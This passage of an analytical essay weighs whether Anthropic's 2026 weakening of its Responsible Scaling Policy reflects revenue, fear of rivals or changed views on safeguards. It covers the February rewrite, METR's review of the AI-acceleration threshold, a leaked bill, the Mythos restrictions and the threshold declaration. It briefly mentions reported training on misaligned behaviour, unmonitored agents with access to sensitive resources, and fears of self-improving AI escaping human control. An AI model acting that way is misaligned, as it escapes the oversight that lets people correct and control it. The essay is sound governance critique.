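The biology row in the table shows how Anthropic's own plans differ from its advice to the industry. For models that could help make weapons far worse than past pandemics, it recommends much stronger security than level 3. For its own models, it plans to extend level 3 protections to more uses, do research and advise policymakers. The company has thus declined to guarantee the protections it thinks would be adequate.

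The rewrite also added obligations for Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, show its staff the unredacted versions, and pay for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The new policy has a section headed "Internal transparency" whose stated aim is accountability, and both terms appear in the title of one of Sharma's confidential documents. The terms are too common to show whether Anthropic adopted some of his proposals or whether he was arguing against parts of a rewrite that colleagues were presumably drafting before he left.

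A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained the rewrite in a blog post the same day. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead the tests turned out to be ambiguous, as the release of Opus 4.6 had just shown. A model that passed the quick biology tests might be dangerous, but passing didn't prove it. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. Those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

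Anthropic also said governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. It doubted that one company could provide the safeguards its highest levels would need, and cited a report in which the research organization RAND called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would "lose their ability to do safety research". Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen".

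Most of these reasons are about competitors, governments or the quality of the tests. Revenue isn't among them, but one passage of the blog post involves a partly commercial judgment about which costs are reasonable. Anthropic writes there that it had put level 3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and that this might not be true of higher levels.

The argument about rivals also depends on money, because a long pause would cut revenue much faster than computing costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an operating loss, and $895.4 billion in computing commitments. Fear of rivals and the need for revenue are therefore almost the same reason to avoid a year-long pause.

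The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and OpenAI stayed in the race. Anthropic could likewise have kept a promise to pause for a few weeks, or until an outside body had reviewed the evidence, without losing its place to rivals. It gave up the promise for pauses of any length, and its argument about rivals doesn't justify going that far.

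In Anthropic's favour, it rejected the easier option of defining its level 4 and 5 safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, writing that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Changing a promise openly before it becomes due is also better than breaking it later. But a promise to pause is only useful if it limits a company's flexibility when the company most wants to keep it.

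The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, raised a different objection in *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. It argued that when companies loosen their commitments, AI development speeds up, which gives every company a reason to loosen them further. Anthropic's reasoning may therefore make sense for one company and still make the outcomes it fears more likely. By July, Axios was reporting a retreat across the industry in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A retreat by several companies at once suggests a shared pressure, but that pressure could come from customers, competitors or both.

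Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, was harsher. She thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policy had always neglected everyday harms in favour of distant catastrophes. On that view, the February rewrite wasn't drift, because Anthropic's commitment to safety had been weak from the start. The filters Anthropic built to meet level 3 are evidence against her view, since they were difficult to build and the old policy required them.

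### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also write that the company uses its safety image to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

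*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include Nobel laureates, legal scholars, prominent safety advocates, people who run other AI companies, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This range makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but also less informative, because Verdon and a campaigner for a pause can't want the same thing from Anthropic. Few of the signatories have inside knowledge of the company.

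Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, so "quietly" is unfair. The word better fits the May 2025 change to the security standard, though that change is in the public changelog. The charge of racing is accurate, and Anthropic's own prospectus supports it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety faulted the company for presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

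The statement accuses Anthropic of using safety to raise money. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That is closer to Zarkesh's account of a company racing out of conviction than to commercial drift, and it could be true of a company that had never changed a decision for money.

Amodei had answered most of these charges in October, in a reply to the campaigner Nathan Calvin. He wrote that much of what Calvin criticized followed from Anthropic's long-standing "race to the top" strategy, which he said worked far better when the company was at the frontier. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange, adds that Amodei defended the February changes as necessary for flexibility. He gave the same defence of a second, weaker set of rules, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin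 said places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei's reply explains why Anthropic wants to be near the frontier, but not why it couldn't keep some version of the promise to stop.

### The August risk report

The February policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two.

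*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, the evaluation group that had reviewed Anthropic's earlier reports, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

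In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR itself estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic was at fault for telling the public that it hadn't crossed the line while telling its reviewers that it might well have.

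Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with much of what METR had found. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's work, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". His wording describes the evidence fairly and would have been better for the public report than the sentence Anthropic published.

A commercial motive only partly explains the omission. Crossing the threshold brings more scrutiny, and a company preparing to sell shares might want to avoid an alarming headline. But investors tend to like fast progress, so Anthropic could have impressed them by announcing that its research had doubled in speed. Caution about an uncertain number, or a wish to avoid the extra obligations, seems at least as likely a reason as money.

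Anthropic also disclosed much in that report that reflected badly on it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses some of these disclosures, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company managing its image before a listing could have left these out more easily than a number that METR was about to check.

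### The leaked bill

In October 2026 the press published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and that its wording seemed meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. He also thought it would make it enormously hard for the federal government to block one. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the bill it was based on. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

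Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better and took responsibility. The Next Web reported that the company called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Self-interest is easier to see in this draft than in the critics' other examples from 2026. A high bar to government action protects a company's products, and one federal law is cheaper to follow than fifty state laws. But the draft would have helped Anthropic's rivals just as much, so fear of less careful competitors can't explain it. An Anthropic motivated by that fear should have wanted regulators who could stop those competitors quickly.

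Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had spent most of the year fighting the Pentagon's attempt to punish it. Having recently seen officials misuse a broad power, it might reasonably have wanted courts to check the government's power over AI companies. That could explain the high bar, but not why powers would be taken away from the states.

### Restraint and what it cost

The best-known evidence on the other side is Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic had found "nation-state-level hacking ability" in the model. In April, under the name Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations so that they could fix their software before others could attack it. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with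 safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales. It has not published a figure for the loss. If the restriction held back 5% of sales, for example, two months would have cost a little under $600 million at the third quarter's rate, and somewhat less at the spring's lower rate. Even $600 million is a small part of what the company earns in a year.

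Commercial motives could explain some of this. A major attack carried out with Claude would have invited lawsuits and frightened corporate customers, and early access pleased the kind of large organization that Anthropic sells to. Still, Anthropic was certain to lose sales and those benefits were speculative, so it made a real sacrifice, though a short one. Later restrictions don't deserve the same credit, because the US government asked for them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions a directive for Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds.

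The delayed training run that Zarkesh reported could be a larger sacrifice, since it postpones the next product while Anthropic keeps paying for computing power. But the company was evidently short of computing power. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, enough to turn the previous quarter's profit into a loss. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers, so a delay might even have increased revenue for a while. To judge what the delay cost, outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and how Anthropic used the chips in the meantime.

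Anthropic also let METR look unusually closely at its research. From 12 August to 29 October, it shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and forecasts, and let staff give interviews. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR called the access "unprecedented". METR had far more to work with than an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report. METR takes no payment for such work.

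However, METR did not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive. Safety and profit are both reasons to withhold such details, because a secret that would help a rival build dangerous AI faster would also help it win customers.

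The access took up Anthropic staff time and created some risk of leaks. In return, a respected outside group confirmed, two weeks before the listing, that Anthropic's models were improving very quickly. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also given some access by taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but Anthropic showed more than they did.

### Declaring a threshold met

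Early in November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic declared that it had done so on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models.

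The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgment is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring a threshold met before it had to. The July version of the policy lets the company act on what it expects as well as on what it has observed, and it did. But because of the February rewrite, the declaration required less of Anthropic than it once would have. The old policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to show adequate safeguards or stop. Under the February rules, crossing the threshold mainly called for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of the company's own development work, and a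 risk report with outside review, and the declaration didn't keep Mythos 5.2 off the market.

A commercial motive would also explain the timing. A company about to sell $81 billion of shares can't safely leave an outdated statement about its main risk in its prospectus, and investors could read the declaration as good news about the product. The declaration is evidence that Anthropic applies its new rules, but not that it would have obeyed the old ones.

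### Three causes that look alike

Revenue is one possible cause of the weaker commitments. Another is fear of less careful rivals. Jacob Coxon thought people at Anthropic believed that "no one else will act responsibly". A third is that Anthropic changed its mind about which safeguards work. Critics often combine the first two. For example, a 2025 critique summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF* blamed fundraising and competitive pressures together.

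In the February rewrite, Anthropic replaced its fixed lists of controls with a demand for strong arguments that a model is safe, but it also stopped promising to wait for such an argument. A changed view of safeguards explains the first change but not the second, because someone can think the old lists were useless and still refuse to launch a model without a convincing case for its safety.

Fear of rivals explains the missing promise better than money does. It also explains why Anthropic still commits to delaying when it has a clear lead, which a company that cared only about revenue would have no reason to do. Anthropic gives up little by making that commitment, though, because it will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

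Fear of rivals also implies a duty that the other two causes don't. So8res argues that people who build superintelligence because others would do it worse have an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances". Amodei has done some of this. On 12 September he called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down by itself. A joint slowdown could suit a profit-seeking company too, by saving it the cost of training and protecting its place in the market. Future choices would be more revealing if the three causes pointed in different directions:

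| What would happen | Revenue predicts | Fear of rivals predicts | A changed view of safeguards predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading companies are offered a verifiable slowdown that would cost Anthropic its lead | Refusal | Acceptance, if the others' safety is verified too | Acceptance, if it relies on safeguards that Anthropic thinks work |
| Anthropic gains a clear lead | Faster releases | A delay to improve safety | No change without new evidence |
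| Better tests show plainly that a model is dangerous | Continued flexibility | Continued flexibility while rivals are close | A return to firm limits |
| A safeguard would cut sales without slowing research | Reluctance | Adoption | Adoption, if tests show that it works |

The last row is the easiest to observe because it doesn't require a treaty or a scientific advance. Anthropic's strict filters on biology questions and its restriction of Mythos Preview both fit that row and are evidence against revenue as the main cause, while the leaked bill is evidence for it.

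Outsiders would learn more from internal records than from any of this. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So someone must have made a case for the February rewrite, probably in writing. If that case included forecasts of how a pause would affect sales or the funding round that closed twelve days earlier, revenue mattered. It would be just as useful to know whether anyone proposed keeping a limited promise to pause and, if so, why the board turned it down.
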